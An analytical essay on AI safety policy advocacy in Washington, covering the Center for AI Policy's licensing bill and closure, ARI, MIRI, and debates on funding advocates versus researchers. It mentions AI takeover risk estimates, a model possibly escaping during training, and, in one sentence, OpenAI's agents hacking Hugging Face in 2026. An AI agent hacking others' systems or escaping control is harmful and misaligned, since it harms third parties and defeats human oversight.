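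| Level of concern | Systems covered at first | Developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Fewer than 10²⁴ operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium | At least 10²⁴ operations, unless a higher level applies | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop and report if the system scores 80 per cent on a listed test |
| High | Systems with an ability that poses a major security risk, or at or near the frontier of AI | Get separate permits for the hardware, the training, the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its release |
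| Extremely high | The most dangerous systems | Take further precautions |

Developers of specialised systems, such as those that forecast the weather or detect fraud, could use an application form of less than two pages. For other high-concern systems, officials would score each application on factors such as the developer's plan for detecting accidents, insurance and reputation. Senior officials couldn't own shares in AI companies or have worked at a leading AI laboratory in the previous three years.

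thezvi was impressed by how much the drafters had thought of, including the danger that a model might escape during training. The main objection was to the scoring. The bill didn't say what score would earn a permit, so a company could spend a fortune on a system without knowing whether it could release it, and officials could refuse an applicant they disliked. thezvi wanted more fixed requirements. A year later Green-Lowe made much the same complaint about funders, who had left him to build an organisation without telling him what results they expected.

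Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute rejected the whole idea, calling the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning the government would stop speech before anyone heard it. thezvi discounted this because Cato objects to so many bills, but didn't claim that the permits would survive in court.

CAIP rewrote the bill in April 2025 to appeal more to Republicans. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the new version exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. Private auditors would check the largest systems first, and a smaller federal office would review the audits and issue or withhold permits for release. Wholesalers who sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report the sales, and large data centres would have to check who their customers were.

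The new version also let a court make any one party pay for all the damage if a developer, the maker of a plug-in and a user caused a catastrophe together. A rich developer therefore couldn't avoid paying by leaving the risky part to a partner with no money. Private groups could sue only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in damage, but the federal government could sue on the public's behalf.

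CAIP didn't ask for a pause in AI development. Green-Lowe found that congressional staff responded to that idea with blank stares and ended the meeting soon afterwards. But he pointed out that the government lacked a list of the country's data centres and enough experts to enforce a pause if it ever wanted one, both of which the bill would have provided.

The 2024 version had no sponsor in Congress when CAIP announced it. One reader thought publicising a bill with no supporters was honest but made AI safety look weak. In May 2025 Green-Lowe still had to explain why he hadn't found a powerful sponsor.

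Some later federal proposals share CAIP's interest in outside checks. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a draft under which licensed auditors would review companies' safety measures, but companies wouldn't need approval before releasing a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office covers another bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose full name includes "independent evaluation". Neither document credits CAIP. Other groups have promoted outside auditors too, so the resemblance is weak evidence that CAIP influenced anyone.

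### Two years of meetings

CAIP counted 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 46 appearances in the mainstream press. Green-Lowe wrote that his staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. But 406 meetings in just under two years is about 50 a quarter, so CAIP could have met that often with only a small share of the offices of Congress's 535 members.

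Green-Lowe says three congressional offices accepted changes to their bills. Some changes, for example, would have given a safety office more powers or protected its officials' financial independence. He didn't name the congressional offices, because that would break Washington's rules of discretion, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of the three bills passed, which he blames on an unusually unproductive Congress.

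His best public example is the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop ways for laboratories to check who is ordering synthetic DNA. The danger is that a terrorist might design a pathogen with AI and then order the parts by post. CAIP was the only organisation listed as supporting the bill, which didn't pass either. Williams cites research suggesting that bills with more endorsements attract more co-sponsors, but one endorsement can't have made much difference.

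CAIP also had smaller requests. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) asked for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and protection for whistleblowers. For 2025, its *CAIP work* lists whistleblowers, cybersecurity and safety planning by developers of the most advanced models. By spring 2025, several offices had invited CAIP to suggest additions to the annual defence and spending bills. It had submitted fifteen, but had to close before it could follow through on most of them.

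CAIP's publications covered much more than catastrophes, and the same list includes articles on AI in sports betting, fake product reviews, horror films and the Super Bowl. CAIP used these familiar subjects to meet staff who would never have come to an event about human extinction. The LTFF manager who feared that CAIP would trade honesty for influence also thought it was confusing AI that makes mistakes with AI that deceives people and wipes them out. Green-Lowe sent him three articles in which CAIP had stated the larger danger openly. The list is consistent with both descriptions, since it also includes pieces on AI systems that lie and on the loss of human control.

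Williams says nobody really knows whether any of this made the world safer. He thinks CAIP's purpose was to have a detailed bill and good contacts ready for when a disaster made Congress want to act. That may well be a sensible plan, but a funder can't tell from the first two years whether it is working.

### Why the money stopped

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) saw its income fall by more than half in 2025. Green-Lowe asked Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, LTFF, Manifund, MIRI and two individual donors for funding, but received none. By early May CAIP had about $150,000 left, barely more than a month's costs, and he appealed to the public. One donor, who had compared similar groups in 2024, gave $10,000. CAIP stopped most of its work in June, keeping a small reserve so that it could still review federal bills in confidence and support its volunteers.

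Green-Lowe later published the refusals. Open Philanthropy's grantmaker praised CAIP's policy work but doubted its "political aptitudes" and thought its lobbying record was too weak to meet the "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. The grantmaker added that there weren't enough donors to fund all the good 501(c)(4) groups. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that its donors didn't have enough money even for the better opportunities available to them. Macroscopic sent little more than a polite refusal.

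Part of the problem was CAIP's legal form. Green-Lowe thought about 40 per cent of its work could have gone through a 501(c)(3) charity, and a donor had promised money for one, but the tax authorities hadn't yet approved it. If he was right about the share, a charity could have covered about $640,000 of CAIP's annual budget, leaving nearly $1 million to raise from donors willing to pay for lobbying.

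Williams began his account believing that funders opposed advocacy. People who knew the funders persuaded him that CAIP's own failings mattered more than he had thought. They told him CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. The staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, which contributed to two founding members leaving early. Because Williams had strong reason to blame the funders, his change of mind is some of the best evidence that their doubts were about CAIP. He still thinks the funders hold advocacy to too high a standard.

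Thomas Larsen was one of the founders who left. According to Green-Lowe, he went in spring 2024 because he had found political change harder than he expected, thought there was too little time left, and preferred research and writing. He later helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. Some readers suspected that donors had trusted Larsen more than his organisation, and Green-Lowe came to agree. If so, funders gave too much weight to one person's change of career, although a founder who decides that his own organisation can't succeed does know more about it than almost anyone else.

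### What the refusals tell an outsider

The commenter who hesitated to back CAIP after the large funders had refused thought that other small donors should be wary too, because outsiders hear a group's case for itself but not the private criticism that funders hear. The commenter added that if the only obstacle had been the difficulty of funding politics, the large funders would probably have recommended CAIP to donors with fewer restrictions, or said publicly that it did good work.

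How much the refusals prove depends on whether the funders reached their decisions separately. Suppose that any funder turns down 70 per cent of good advocacy groups and 95 per cent of bad ones, and that a donor starts out thinking CAIP equally likely to be either. After eight independent refusals, the chance that it is a good one is

0.7⁸ ÷ (0.7⁸ + 0.95⁸) ≈ 8 per cent

But if all eight relied on the same two informed people, the donor has really learned only two opinions:

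0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.95²) ≈ 35 per cent

The second figure is still unfavourable to CAIP, but a donor who sees a small chance of an enormous benefit might accept those odds.

The opinions may not have been independent. The SFF recommender relied on people in Washington, and another funder told CAIP that it had heard poor reports from third parties. But LTFF had turned CAIP down in March 2024, when other donors were still making large donations. SFF had also supported CAIP more than once before, so the funders who knew it weren't unanimous.

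Green-Lowe replied that he would have accepted the funders' judgement if anyone had told him whom he had offended or which proposal was unrealistic. He said they gave him only their conclusions and had published no criteria he could measure his work against. This complaint is partly unfair to Open Philanthropy, which did publish a list of considerations and told him by email that it doubted his group's lobbying record. But he is right that it didn't explain in either place what a good record would look like, such as how many bills a group with CAIP's budget should have changed.

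At least one donor said it estimated how much good a group's favoured laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe didn't see why this counted against CAIP, whose bill was less likely to pass than most but would have done much more good. A bill worth 1,000 units of safety with a 1 per cent chance of passing is as valuable as one worth 20 units with a 50 per cent chance. But a donor pays for the change a group makes to those chances, and with no sponsor in Congress, CAIP had little evidence that it had raised its bill's chances from, say, 1 per cent to 2.

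The funders can fairly be criticised for not publishing their standards, but that failure isn't evidence that CAIP deserved the money.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation

By contrast, Open Philanthropy gave ARI, a 501(c)(4), $3 million in general support over two years (*Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*). It gave the same amount, also for general support over two years, to ARI's charitable partner, which does policy research and education (*Center for Responsible Innovation General Support*). Together the grants provide $3 million a year, nearly twice what CAIP needed to keep its full team.

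The total may be much higher. An AI-written profile on Impala, a website about non-profits, says the Open Philanthropy Action Fund contributed $16.8 million to ARI. The profile calls this a substantial part of ARI's revenue but lists that revenue as only $501,700, so the two figures can't be from the same year. Without a tax filing to support it, the $16.8 million is unconfirmed.

According to Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, ARI took in $501,673 in 2023, spent $23,064 and had no employees. It therefore had most of that year's income unspent before it hired anyone, whereas CAIP had already started lobbying with volunteers and new recruits.

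ARI's president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and he later helped found Public First, the election network. Williams describes ARI as the largest team working on AI policy in Washington and says it aims to cover the whole subject. It works on both present harms and catastrophic risks, including AI helping people make biological weapons. Green-Lowe thought ARI was well suited to promoting moderate bills, such as ones to increase funding for voluntary federal standards, while CAIP pushed for binding rules.

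The clearest public result came in mid-2025, when Republican leaders tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, ARI helped organise a letter of opposition from 260 state lawmakers, split almost equally between the parties. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Governors, state attorneys general and children's groups had also fought it, so it is unclear how many votes ARI changed. The opponents won without CAIP, which had laid off most of its staff the month before.

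Longterm Wiki also says that ARI has spent $2.1 million on lobbying, but doesn't say over what period. That is nearly seven times the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent in 2025. Yet some donors call the Action Fund the largest AI safety 501(c)(4). Either the $2.1 million covers several years or those donors weren't counting ARI as an AI safety group.

Open Philanthropy also funded advocacy by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank. It gave $552,500 (*Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy*) and then a final $423,500 (*Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant*). An exit grant gives a group time to find other donors. The exit fits what Luke Muehlhauser said about Good Ventures and conservative advocacy, but the grant record doesn't give a reason.

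### What set ARI apart from CAIP

Green-Lowe's supporters tend to favour the explanation that CAIP's message put funders off. CAIP talked openly about human extinction and called for the power to block new models, which might frighten a cautious donor. In its email, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its skill at politics. It didn't object to the bill or to the talk of catastrophe, though a polite refusal may leave out the real reason.

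Differences in staff are a better-supported explanation. A former congressman can telephone old colleagues, while CAIP started with nobody who had worked in politics. By 2025 its government relations team included three people with at least ten years' experience each. The funders may have been judging the earlier team, or the turnover that came with replacing it. Open Philanthropy's grantmaker did write that CAIP's lobbying record was better than they had first thought.

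CAIP was also unlucky with timing. Its costs peaked in early 2025, just as donors withdrew, and it had saved almost nothing from the good year. Green-Lowe says the team's size had seemed modest when he chose it. But a group that depends on a few donors needs more than a month of reserves, because any of them can change their mind. A more experienced director might have avoided the mistake of saving so little.

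The influence of personal relationships on funding is the hardest factor to judge. Some donors may have backed CAIP because they knew Larsen, or ARI because they knew Carson, but the published grant records are too brief to show whether this happened.

### MIRI's change of course

MIRI turned to policy after losing confidence in its technical research. In 2020 its leaders reported that the research programme they had started in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. The public response to ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also made political action look more feasible.

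MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until scientists understand such systems far better. Green-Lowe said this kind of request ended meetings in Congress. MIRI wanted people to take the idea seriously first, and its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares wrote a bestselling book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

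MIRI also set up a technical governance team, which studies how such an agreement could work in practice, including how countries could check each other's compliance. In November 2025 the team published a complete draft, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.

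These limits are strict. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, is thought to have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the proposed maximum. The FRONTIER Act treats a model as "frontier" only from 10²⁶ operations, according to Rep. Trahan's office. CAIP's 2024 bill used MIRI's figure of 10²⁴, but only as the threshold at which a developer would have to register and test a system.

The draft answers several questions that Green-Lowe found unanswered in published ideas about monitoring computers, such as which chips to count and what to do about research that gets round the limits. By his standards, this is drafting work done by a technical research institute. But no government has adopted the draft, and the team acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, so the text will matter only if someone persuades the people who could sign it.

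MIRI could afford to turn to policy in 2024 because it already had money. Open Philanthropy recommended about $14 million in grants to it between 2016 and 2020, when it was a technical organisation. In 2021 it received about $20 million in cryptocurrency, roughly $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4.4 million from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. It didn't hold another public fundraiser until December 2025, when it asked for $6 million and SFF offered to match the first $1.6 million. No grantmaker had to approve the change, so MIRI's survival is weak evidence of whether funders would have paid for it.

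### What three cases can prove

| | CAIP | ARI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Four volunteers, 2023 | Washington lobbying group, 2023 | Research institute dating from 2000; turned to policy in 2024 |
| Main product | Model federal bill and meetings with Congress | Broad lobbying and policy research | Book, public campaign and draft international agreement |
| Main known funders | SFF and individual donors | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy until 2020; cryptocurrency donors; SFF |
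| Outcome | Closed most operations in June 2025 | Still active; helped oppose the ban on state AI laws | Still active; no government has adopted the draft |

CAIP's closure doesn't show that funders reject advocacy. Open Philanthropy was giving ARI at least $1.5 million a year for its 501(c)(4) alone, and SFF had funded several lobbying groups, including CAIP. A funder can believe in advocacy but think a particular group does it badly, just as funders who believe in research turn down most research proposals.

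ARI's success also does not show that advocacy gets enough money, because ARI could be the only group that cleared a funding bar set too high. In its email, Open Philanthropy said there were several good advocacy groups and not enough donors for them all, which suggests a shortage. Williams estimated that direct advocacy receives between 1 and 15 per cent of AI safety spending, with a rough best guess of $20 million a year. He based this largely on public grant lists, which probably miss some political gifts. Anthropic's donation to Public First Action in February 2026 was as large as his estimate for a whole year, so the estimate is already out of date.

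The three organisations also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. ARI had a broader message than CAIP, better-known leaders and money in the bank before it hired. MIRI had a more radical message than either, but also large savings and a long history. Of these differences, reserves have the clearest effect, because a group with two years of money can survive a bad year of fundraising, and CAIP couldn't. But reserves come from earlier donors, so they also depend on whom donors trust.

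The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) has not been replaced since it stopped operating. Williams knew of no other advocacy group still developing a federal bill strong enough to reduce the catastrophic risks substantially, and several people told him they would welcome a successor. CAIP says that to restart it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, a minimum of about $900,000. Coefficient Giving expected to give away $1 billion in 2026. If nobody funds CAIP or a similar group, a general shortage of money will no longer be a good explanation. The reason will have to be doubt about the people or the policy, or a scarcity of donors who can fund lobbying.

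## Arguments over where the next person or dollar does most good

A successor to CAIP is worth funding only if another advocacy group would do more good than whatever else the money could buy. The census of advocates and researchers doesn't measure this, and an unequal split between them is a mistake only if the next person or dollar would do more good on the smaller side.

Nobody has measured this for AI safety, so people argue from analogies, arithmetic and political science.

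### Carpenters and surveyors

Jason Green-Lowe's main argument is about staffing. He imagines a builder who has a year to put up as many houses as possible on 300 acres. A full-time surveyor makes sense on a crew of 1,000, because a slightly better layout helps everyone else, but not on a crew of two. If the crew has one carpenter and five surveyors, the builder should retrain a surveyor as a carpenter, even if it takes six months, because half a year of a second carpenter's work builds more houses than a full year of extra surveying.

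Green-Lowe argues that AI governance should have more advocates than researchers. He thinks advocates work directly on changing AI companies' incentives, while researchers help mainly by making advocates more effective, so a researcher is worth more when there are more advocates to help. He values abstract work even less, because he thinks it has to pass through several other groups before it changes anything. He would accept a few pure academics if the field had thousands of advocates.

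Green-Lowe doesn't put this into a formula, but a simple one shows what his conclusion depends on:

impact = A^a × R^b

Suppose impact is proportional to A^a × R^b, where A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and the exponents a and b set how much each group matters. If a is 1, 10 per cent more advocates means 10 per cent more impact. Moving one person from research to advocacy raises impact by a fraction of about a/A and lowers it by about b/R. The best mix is where these are equal, so R/A = b/a. If the two groups matter equally, there should be as many advocates as researchers.

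The table applies the formula to the 55.75 advocates and 202.5 researchers in Green-Lowe's census. In every row, a and b add up to 2.

| How much each group matters | Best number of advocates | Best number of researchers | Gain over the present split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates three times as much | 194 | 65 | 266% |
| Equally | 129 | 129 | 48% |
| Researchers twice as much | 86 | 172 | 8% |
| Researchers 3.6 times as much | 56 | 203 | None |

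The present split is best only if research matters about 3.6 times as much as advocacy. But someone who thinks research matters twice as much has little reason to worry, since the best split would add only 8 per cent. The gains also depend on the exponents, a and b, adding up to 2. If both are one half rather than 1, an equal split is still best, but the gain from moving to it falls from 48 to 22 per cent.

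In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA suggests having one advocate, or perhaps three, for each researcher.

### Testing the model

Research accumulates, but the formula treats it as something the field uses up each year. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper on inspecting chip clusters is still available, whereas a congressional aide who understood the problem in 2023 may have changed jobs. If researchers have already built up 1,000 person-years of useful work, another person-year adds 0.1 per cent to that total, while one more advocate increases the number of advocates by 1.8 per cent. This strengthens Green-Lowe's case, but the percentages overstate by how much, because papers about AI go out of date quickly.

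A bigger problem for his argument is that advocates aren't the only people who use the research. Officials, legislators' staff and company employees read it too, and people outside the movement drafted several of the policies on his own list of orphaned policies. If 150 such people rely on the research as much as the advocates do, then about 206 people in total use the work of 202.5 researchers, and the researchers would no longer look so underused. He could answer that officials rarely read a paper unless an advocate brings it to them. That is often true, but then his argument depends on how many papers they do read, which nobody has counted.

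People also can't switch jobs as easily as the formula assumes. Green-Lowe writes that the best advocates tend to be extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers and can read their feelings, and that these traits are uncommon among researchers. If researchers who switch are half as effective as existing advocates, and a and b both equal 1, the best plan is to move about 45 people instead of 73, and the gain drops from 48 per cent to 9. If they are less than 28 per cent as effective, the best plan is to move nobody.

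This objection matters less for new funding, because a funder can hire someone who already knows how to lobby. Under the same assumptions, the next advocate adds 1.8 per cent to impact and the next researcher adds 0.5 per cent. The model therefore gives more support to hiring advocates than to Green-Lowe's proposal to turn as many academic researchers as possible into advocates.

The formula also can't represent harm, because impact always rises with A. If one in four new advocates does as much harm as each of the others does good, the four together add only as much as two helpful ones. The formula also omits the funders' worry that one careless advocate may deter officials from meeting the others.

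### Three reasons to wait

Some people accept that the field will eventually need many more advocates but would rather add them gradually. Green-Lowe groups their reasons into three: the policies are unproven, the movement hasn't learned how to advocate, and it has too few senior political people.

Green-Lowe spends most of his effort on the first, which is close to Luke Muehlhauser's doubt about whether a given policy would help or harm. He thinks this doubt was reasonable when the field was new but no longer is. The policies he favours mostly require a company to get a second opinion before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars to make. That opinion might come from an auditor, an insurer, a regulator, a safety researcher with whistleblower protection, or a lawyer worried about being sued. An executive gets much of the profit from an early release and bears little of the harm if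 it goes badly wrong, so Green-Lowe thinks almost any such check is better than none.

He also addresses concerns that regulation might backfire. He doubts companies would move abroad, since they already put up with Silicon Valley's rents and taxes, and Congress could soften a rule if the threat became credible. A law that later became outdated would still protect people in the meantime, and CAIP's bill included an office to keep its technical thresholds current. He responds to the concern that rules could entrench the biggest companies by arguing that a company that can spend $1 billion on computing power can afford a $1 million audit.

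His answer on cost doesn't settle whether strict rules are worthwhile. He estimates that they would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. If a life is worth $1 million, a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion, so the cost of compliance is trivial. But by the same calculation, a law that made the disaster 0.1 percentage points more likely would do $1 trillion of damage. The larger the stakes, the more important it is to know whether a policy helps or hurts.

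Protecting whistleblowers could hardly make a catastrophe more likely, but a licensing system might if it drove development to a country with no safety rules. Green-Lowe gives good reasons to think it wouldn't, but the risk remains. So his reply is a good argument for starting to advocate the safest measures now, but a weaker one for strict measures.

He is more convincing on the second reason, that the movement hasn't learned how to advocate. Full-time advocates improve by giving the same pitch repeatedly and seeing how politicians react. People who only write papers don't get that practice, so waiting teaches them little. But learning by doing means making mistakes in front of officials, and CAIP's experience suggests that a group can run out of money before it benefits from what it learns.

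Green-Lowe says that willpower, flexibility and money would solve the shortage of senior people. CAIP gives this some support because it hired experienced lobbyists, but that took until 2025, which is a reason to begin early. A funder who waits for experienced leaders before paying for advocacy may wait a long time, because experienced people seldom leave good jobs for a field that isn't hiring.

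Green-Lowe responds to all three reasons by arguing that delay is also risky. If dangerous systems may arrive within a few years, an advocate who isn't ready until 2030 may be too late to help.

### Policy windows

Another argument for waiting is that politicians will do little until something frightens them, and a lot soon afterwards. It draws on the work of the political scientist John Kingdon, who wanted to know why some subjects suddenly get attention while others never do. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he and his colleagues carried out 247 interviews over four years in the late 1970s with people in and around the US federal government who dealt with health and transport.

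Kingdon described three "streams" that run mostly separately. In the first, officials notice problems, often because of a crisis or a change in a statistic. In the second, specialists develop and criticise possible policies, sometimes for many years. The third is politics, including elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change gives people a chance to push their favoured solution. The window usually closes soon, and someone has to connect the three streams before it does. Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur.

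One of his cases is the health maintenance organisation, a kind of prepaid medical group. In 1970 the Nixon administration wanted a way to hold down medical costs. Paul Ellwood, a doctor from Minnesota, presented officials with a proposal for encouraging prepaid groups, and they soon took it up. Prepaid medicine was already decades old, but Ellwood had a plan that suited the administration's problem, and he was at the right meeting to present it.

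Kingdon's account gives both ready drafts and advocates a role, at different times. A solution has to exist before the policy window opens, because nobody has time to develop one afterwards. It also has to look workable, though it needn't be a complete bill. But he also found that policy entrepreneurs spend years "softening up" officials and other specialists with speeches, papers and meetings, so that the idea is familiar when the window opens. He thought successful entrepreneurs had some claim to a hearing, good political connections or negotiating skill, and a great deal of persistence. Relationships can't be prepared in advance and then set aside until needed, as a draft can.

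A reader of the CeSIA head's essay raised the same question, citing a similar idea of Milton Friedman's. The reader thought plans might mostly be useful after opinion shifts, so it would make sense to prepare them and wait. The CeSIA head agreed that ready plans matter, but replied that in a crisis officials choose plans that already have advocates and come from people they trust. Without such backing, he said, worse ideas win by default.

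His own experience of a window was mixed. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model made governments worry about AI and cyberattacks. Although he argues for more advocates, he allows that the model, and the meeting between Anthropic and the White House that followed, may have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than all the campaign groups together. But in his meetings with ministers' staff, people understood the danger of hacking and did not look beyond it, and some asked whether the model was just hype. He says CeSIA tried to use the moment but was too slow.

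A crisis seems to create an opportunity for action on the problem it exposes, but advocates concerned about a different danger may be unable to use it. One commenter suggested choosing requests that fit the crisis. After OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the commenter advised Americans to call their representatives, mention the hack and ask for more money for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. An official can agree to that request without first being convinced that AI could cause human extinction.

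Kingdon's theory, which he developed from two areas of policy in one country, is useful for identifying what a particular idea lacks, but it doesn't give a ratio of drafters to advocates. For example, the Chip Security Act has a text and sponsors, so another drafter would add little. The antitrust waiver on Green-Lowe's list still seems to have no draft letter for the Justice Department to sign, so an advocate would have nothing to give the department.

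### Why policies need technical research

Some policies need technical tools that neither drafters nor advocates can supply. Reuel, Soder, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in the position paper *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, compared policy documents from public bodies in the EU, the United States and China with what the technology of the time could do. They found large gaps between what governments proposed and the tools available to carry it out. They asked machine-learning researchers to help close those gaps, and governments to hire more people with technical skills.

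Some existing policy proposals depend on technical tools that have yet to be invented. A law can require companies to test models for dangerous abilities, but someone has to invent a test that is reliable and hard for companies to cheat. MIRI's draft treaty would cap the size of training runs, so inspectors would need a way to tell what a cluster of chips is computing without copying the owner's secrets. Advocates who get such rules enacted before the tools exist may find that nobody can enforce them.

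This is an argument for technical research, but mostly for the kind that helps governments directly, such as better tests, tamper-proof chips and ways to check compliance. A new theory of how to align a superintelligent system might matter more in the end, but an inspector couldn't use it next year. Funders who want to help policy by paying for technical work would therefore have to choose projects that regulators could use.

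The head of CeSIA thinks the basic methods for verifying an international agreement are good enough to start with, and he doubts that a lack of tools is holding governments back. That may be right for counting large clusters of chips, but it would be a risky assumption for rules on research, which is much easier to hide. Verification methods also take years to develop, so somebody has to work on them before politicians ask for them, just as advocates have to start building relationships early.

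The other main argument for technical work is that companies can adopt a safety method without waiting for a law. *Ten people on the inside* describes a company that talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take misalignment seriously, except for about ten employees. The post argues that technical researchers should plan for this case, because political will may well be this low if powerful AI arrives soon. The ten employees can't get the company to stop development, but they might get it to use a safeguard that already works and takes few resources, which a researcher elsewhere may have developed.

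Companies don't always adopt even easy safety measures. The CeSIA head quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who used to think that preventing misalignment would need brilliant new insights. He now thinks that about 40 measures, none of them very hard, would deal with much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many the companies will bother with. Advocates of policy work can cite this to argue that pressure on companies matters more than research. However, the list of measures exists because technical researchers worked on the problem for years.

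Ratings by SaferAI, a group that assesses how companies manage risk, help separate the shortage of policy work from the shortage of technical research. In its 2024 ratings, the best company, Anthropic, scored 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices found at any of them would have scored 59 per cent. Laws or public pressure might close that 24-point gap by getting companies to adopt practices that others already follow. The remaining 41 points would require practices that none of the rated companies had, some of which may not have been invented yet. The ratings don't measure lives saved, so a donor can't use them to decide which gap to fund.

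Engineers can also contribute by building and maintaining safety tools, which is neither research nor advocacy. For example, the head of CeSIA considers constitutional classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers, one of the most effective defences against misuse. More than a year after Anthropic's researchers published the method, he knew of no ready-made version that smaller companies could install, so each company's safety team had to build its own. An engineer could package and maintain one, and if it were cheap enough, a company might agree to use it without a law.

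### Is political will the bottleneck?

The head of CeSIA bases his case for advocacy on how few officials have thought about the worst risks. He describes four stages a policymaker goes through: knowing that serious people are worried, being convinced, pushing for safety, and pushing for it at some personal sacrifice. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums haven't reached the first stage. He thinks most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential people in AI policy have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

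He also searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. About a third mentioned "cyber", 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and only one mentioned "takeover". A reader objected that people can describe a danger without using those words. The reader used an AI model to check each submission and found 108, or 7 per cent, that raised loss of control or something close to it. The CeSIA head then looked at 64 submissions that his tool had flagged for AI pursuing its own goals, found about nine that discussed extinction or a permanent loss of human power, and corrected the essay. The narrower claim still holds, but the word search had made officials and campaigners look less aware of the problem than they were.

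Forty members of Congress, about 7 per cent, have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. The head of CeSIA says the number was a handful in early 2023 and has doubled about every five and a half months. Those two statements are inconsistent, because going from five members to forty takes only three doublings, or about one every thirteen months over that period. The faster rate may describe a shorter period. This matters because at the faster rate, political will might develop without much more advocacy.

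### What Greenblatt's estimates can show

The essay uses numbers from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, to show how much political will could achieve. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of effort. Under Plan A, a strong international agreement allows about ten years of careful safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company has a lead of a few months and uses it for safety work. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that gives it few resources, and under Plan E hardly anyone makes an effort.

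Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 7 per cent under Plan A, 45 per cent under Plan D and 75 per cent under Plan E. The CeSIA head thinks today's world is roughly at Plan D, so he calculates that moving to Plan A would cut the risk by 84 per cent. Greenblatt commented under the CeSIA head's essay that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction. His newer figure for Plan A is about 19 per cent, which would reduce the cut to about 58 per cent. He also stressed that the result depends on how well people carry out the agreement.

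Even if these guesses are right, the gap between two worlds isn't the value of a dollar spent trying to get from one to the other. That also depends on how much the dollar changes the odds. Suppose a $10 million campaign raises the chance of reaching Plan A instead of Plan D by a tenth of a percentage point. Using the newer figures, it lowers the risk by

0.1% × (45 − 19) = 0.026 percentage points

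If $10 million of technical research cut the risk under Plan D from 45 to 44.9 per cent, and Plan D had an even chance of happening, the research would lower the overall risk by 0.05 percentage points, about twice as much as the campaign. But if the campaign raised the chance of Plan A by half a percentage point, it would lower the risk by much more than the research. Nobody knows how much the campaign would raise the chance of Plan A or how much the research would cut the risk under Plan D, and Greenblatt's estimates don't include either number.

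The scenarios also differ in more than political will. Governments that could agree on Plan A would probably be more competent and trust each other more, which would lower the risk even without the agreement. An advocate who got two reluctant governments to sign the same agreement might not lower it as much. But the CeSIA head is right that advocates can do some good without reaching Plan A, since a shift from Plan D towards Plan C would also help.

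Greenblatt concluded that people should aim mainly at Plans C and D, with particular attention to staff and leaders at the AI companies. For Plan E, he recommended focusing on raising political will. Two people can therefore start from the same numbers and put their effort in different places, because one expects political will to stay low and the other hopes to raise it. The head of CeSIA objects that the framework treats political will as fixed.

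Greenblatt also helped write *AI 2040*, a long scenario in which the will exists, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026. It describes how decisive action by the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction, but thinks it plausible enough to aim for.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that such an agreement could make things worse if it broke down. The agreement would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while companies kept adding computing power, roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, AI systems could start improving themselves using up to 10,000 times as much computing power, and progress would be much faster than if nobody had paused. Campaigners could therefore get the agreement they wanted and still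 increase the danger, which is a reason to fund some more research into what the agreement should contain.

### What readers and critics said

One reader doubted that enforcing today's best practices was the priority, because they might not be enough. The head of CeSIA replied that he meant current and near-future systems, and that measures such as outside testing and incident reports would also help people learn when the methods were failing. Another reader worried that a law built around tests for today's models could give false reassurance if future systems keep learning after release. That is a good reason to let officials update the tests, as CAIP's bill would have done.

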